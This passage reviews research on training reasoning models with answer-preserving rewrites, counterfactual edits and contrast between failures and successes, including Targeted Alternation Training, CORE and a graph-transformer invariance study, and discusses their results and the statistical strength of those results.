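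To test this, they trained RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time, using 1,400 examples for each. The table shows percent accuracy on three kinds of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on each kind of edit helped with that kind and hurt on the other two. Joshi and He also analyze a simplified linear model in which misleading features are as strong as relevant ones. They prove that training on the edits gives worse results than training without them if the edits cover less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

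They propose using more varied edits. When they included more kinds of edit without enlarging the training set, accuracy on text from other sources rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser edits that changed more of each review. Training on these edits improved review classification in-domain and out-of-domain, and in some settings it worked better than training on edits by people.

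### Finding the rewrites that do damage

*Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* (Arraf, Guy and Radinsky, ICML 2026) uses question rewrites that keep the answer the same, such as paraphrases, changes of format and harmless extra details. Most rewrites give a solver no trouble, so training on a random selection wastes much of the effort. Targeted Alternation Training instead searches for the rewrites that lead a particular solver into errors it doesn't recover from.

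The solver first writes two solutions to a question and two to each of five rewrites, which gives 12 traces. The method splits the traces into steps, labels each step with its operation and variables, and merges matching steps into a graph. Each node is a state of the reasoning, and each arrow is a transition that appears in at least one trace.

The method then works backwards from the correct answers. A state is recoverable if some path through the graph leads from it to a correct answer, and irrecoverable otherwise. The arrows that cross from recoverable to irrecoverable states form what Arraf and colleagues call the Solution Boundary Cut:

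E_SBC = {(u, v) : u is recoverable and v is irrecoverable}

Here is an invented graph with five nodes for the price problem:

| Node | Text | Arrows lead to | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The price falls to $30." | B and C | Yes |
| B | "25% of $30 is $7.50." | D | Yes |
| C | "The 25% rise adds $10." | B and E | Yes |
| D | "The final price is $37.50." | – | Yes |
| E | "The final price is $40." | – | No |

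Suppose nine of the 12 traces go from A to B to D. Two go from A to C to E, both in response to the rewrite "A week after taking 25% off a $40 item, a shop marks up the sale price by 25%." The last trace goes from A to C, corrects the mistake, and continues to B and D. The mistake is in C, but C is recoverable because one trace got from there to D. The cut therefore contains only the arrow from C to E. Both of the rewrite's traces crossed that arrow, so the rewrite is a good candidate for training.

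Twelve traces are far fewer than per-step DPO needs to estimate the value of each step in failed solutions, but with so few, where the cut falls depends partly on luck. Without the trace that recovered from C, the method would count C as irrecoverable and move the cut to the arrow from A to C. This would happen about a third of the time if the solver recovered from C in 30% of its attempts. The method may also wrongly merge two different states and count a hopeless one as recoverable because a trace succeeded from the other.

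Arraf and colleagues next train a small neural network to predict which crossings recur for the solver. They turn its most confident predictions into contrasting examples built from rewrites. They use these examples as DPO pairs for models they can train, and put them in the prompt for models they can't.

### Results on tests left out of training

Arraf and colleagues used questions from MMLU-Pro, DROP and Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. They trained on two of the three and tested on the third, so each result measures transfer to a different set of questions. This test is harder than those used in most work on training with wrong solutions.

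The table shows mean accuracy in percent for four solvers: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training examples | Big-Math | MMLU-Pro | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Random | 63.1 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Hard | 62.9 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Positive only | 64.5 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| Targeted | 66.6 | 71.2 | 76.8 |

Targeted training had the highest mean on all three tests. Its clearest advantage was with GPT-4.1-mini on Big-Math, where it raised accuracy from 67.1% to 74.8%, while random and positive-only training both reached 70.5%. The 95% intervals for these scores are only about half a point either way, so test noise is unlikely to explain the difference. For the other three solvers, targeted training beat positive-only training on Big-Math by 0.9 to 2.1 points.

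The evidence is much weaker on MMLU-Pro. Targeted training raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and the intervals before and after training overlap for every solver. Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better with voting at test time (73.0%) than with targeted training (72.8%).

Positive-only training accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain over the untrained solvers. The contrast with failures still seems to help, since positive-only training came second to targeted training on every test, on average.

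GPT-4.1-mini improved only when its training included rewrites. Its mean score over the three tests was 76.5% both before training and after training without rewrites. Training with random rewrites raised it to 77.9%, and training with targeted rewrites raised it to 81.6%. The choice of rewrites therefore seems to matter more than simply including some.

The method also helped a stronger model without changing its weights. *Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* reports that 200 examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, from 35.4% to 38.1%. If the researchers used all 2,500 questions, the rule of thumb applied to PNS gives a standard error of about 1 point, so the gain is probably real. A comparison with 200 ordinary solved examples would be needed to show how much of the gain came from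 the targeting.

Newer models have raised the score on this test by much more. R&D World (2026) lists 41.4% for GPT-5.5 and 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5, both without tools such as web search. With such tools, Claude Mythos 5 scored 64.5%. A method tuned to GPT-5.2's failures might not help these models, since they may fail on different rewrites.

### Does a failure teach more beside a success?

*CORE* (Nasvytis, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether contrasting a failure with a success works better than using the failure alone. Its method also leaves the solver's weights unchanged, but collects general advice instead of rewritten questions. When the solver fails a training problem, CORE finds a correct trace for the same problem or a similar one. The solver compares the two traces and writes short pieces of advice called insights. One insight for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle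 about moving stacked disks, is to simulate every move before giving the answer.

CORE keeps an insight only if the solver gets the failed problem right in a single attempt with that insight in the prompt. This filter is weak because a useless insight passes whenever the solver happens to succeed anyway. CORE also tracks which insights help on later problems and uses these records to choose up to 25 insights for each new problem.

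The solver was gpt-oss-120b, and the tasks were the Tower of Hanoi, arithmetic word problems, logic-grid puzzles and matchstick equations. With ten training problems per task, CORE raised mean accuracy by 26.8 percentage points. Insights drawn only from failed traces raised it by 23.4 points, and those drawn only from correct traces raised it by 20.3 points.

Contrast therefore added 3.4 points over learning from failures alone. Nasvytis and colleagues ran each method three times. If the failure-only version varied as much between runs as CORE did, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the 3.4-point gain falls just short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors and could be due to chance. The 6.5-point gain over correct traces alone is more convincing.

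Showing the solver a success and a failure helped much less than CORE did. One comparison method put the full text of one similar correct trace and one similar failed trace in the prompt. With ten training problems, its mean accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 46.0% without learning and 71.9% for CORE. The solver apparently benefited more from a stated lesson than from finding the difference itself. But CORE also tested its insights before using them, so some of its advantage may come from that selection.

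### Learning to ignore changes that matter

Training on answer-preserving rewrites teaches a solver to ignore certain changes to a question, but the solver may also learn to ignore similar changes that affect the answer. Suppose the price problem gains the sentence "A friend paid $40 for the same item." The answer is still $37.50. If the added sentence is instead "The shop then takes $2 off at the till", the answer becomes $35.50. A solver that has learned to skip added sentences will answer $37.50 in both cases and get the second one wrong.

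In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) found this kind of damage in neural networks that work on graphs. These are not language models, but graph problems let researchers prove whether an edit changes the answer. In the main task, the model labels each link in a graph as in or out of the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point.

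For example, suppose a link of weight 5 joins points A and B, and a link of weight 1 joins new points C and D. If the only connection between the two pairs is a link from A to C, the tree must keep the link between A and B, because there is no other way to reach B. If a second connection joins B to D, and the two connections have weights 2 and 3, the four links form a loop. The tree with the lowest total weight then leaves out the heaviest link, which is the one between A and B.

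Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to keep its labels when they attached new points through a single link. They then ran three tests. The first used more of these harmless attachments. The second attached new points through two links, in cases where this changed the correct label of an original link. The third lowered the weight of an existing link enough to change the answer, without attaching any points. The table shows four of the results, in percent, for networks of 16 points with up to 16 more attached.

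| Training | Labels wrongly changed by harmless attachments | Response to attachments that matter | Response to changed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| With harmless attachments as extra examples | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| With a strong penalty for changing labels | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Ordinary, with each block processed separately | 0.00 | 98.1 | 99.5 |

Training made the model ignore more attachments, both harmless ones and ones that mattered. Its accuracy on unaltered networks hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The test with changed costs missed it too, because the model had learned to ignore attachments rather than changes in general. A useful check must therefore alter the input in the same way as the training did. For a solver trained on harmless extra sentences, that means adding a sentence that changes the answer, since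 changing $40 to $60 in the price problem might reveal nothing.

The last row shows that the task doesn't force this trade-off. Dong and Qin ran the ordinary model separately on each block, a part of the network that stays connected when any one point is removed. A harmless attachment then can't affect the original blocks. This solution depends on a known property of spanning trees, and there is no equivalent way to separate what matters from what doesn't in an ordinary question.

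A language model may be less vulnerable than the graph transformer because, before any training on rewrites, it has already been trained on many texts in which an extra sentence matters. The graph transformer learned only from generated networks. But in Dong and Qin's experiment, adding harmless attachments as ordinary labelled examples cut the graph transformer's response to attachments that mattered by about 21 points, so the effect doesn't depend on an unusual training method.

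An obvious remedy, which Dong and Qin did not try, is to train on both edits that change the answer and edits that preserve it. Training only on answer-changing edits has the opposite risk, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where a harmless phrase misled the model more often. With both kinds in the training data, a solver would have to read an added sentence to know whether it matters.

The solvers in Arraf and colleagues' experiments could have suffered a similar loss despite their higher accuracy, since the graph transformer's loss didn't show in its accuracy on unaltered networks either. Arraf and colleagues' conference poster reports no test with answer-changing edits. Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets include 947 altered DROP questions that could be used for one. Comparing the solvers on these questions before and after targeted training would be a good first check. New questions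 with added sentences that change the answer would match the training more closely.
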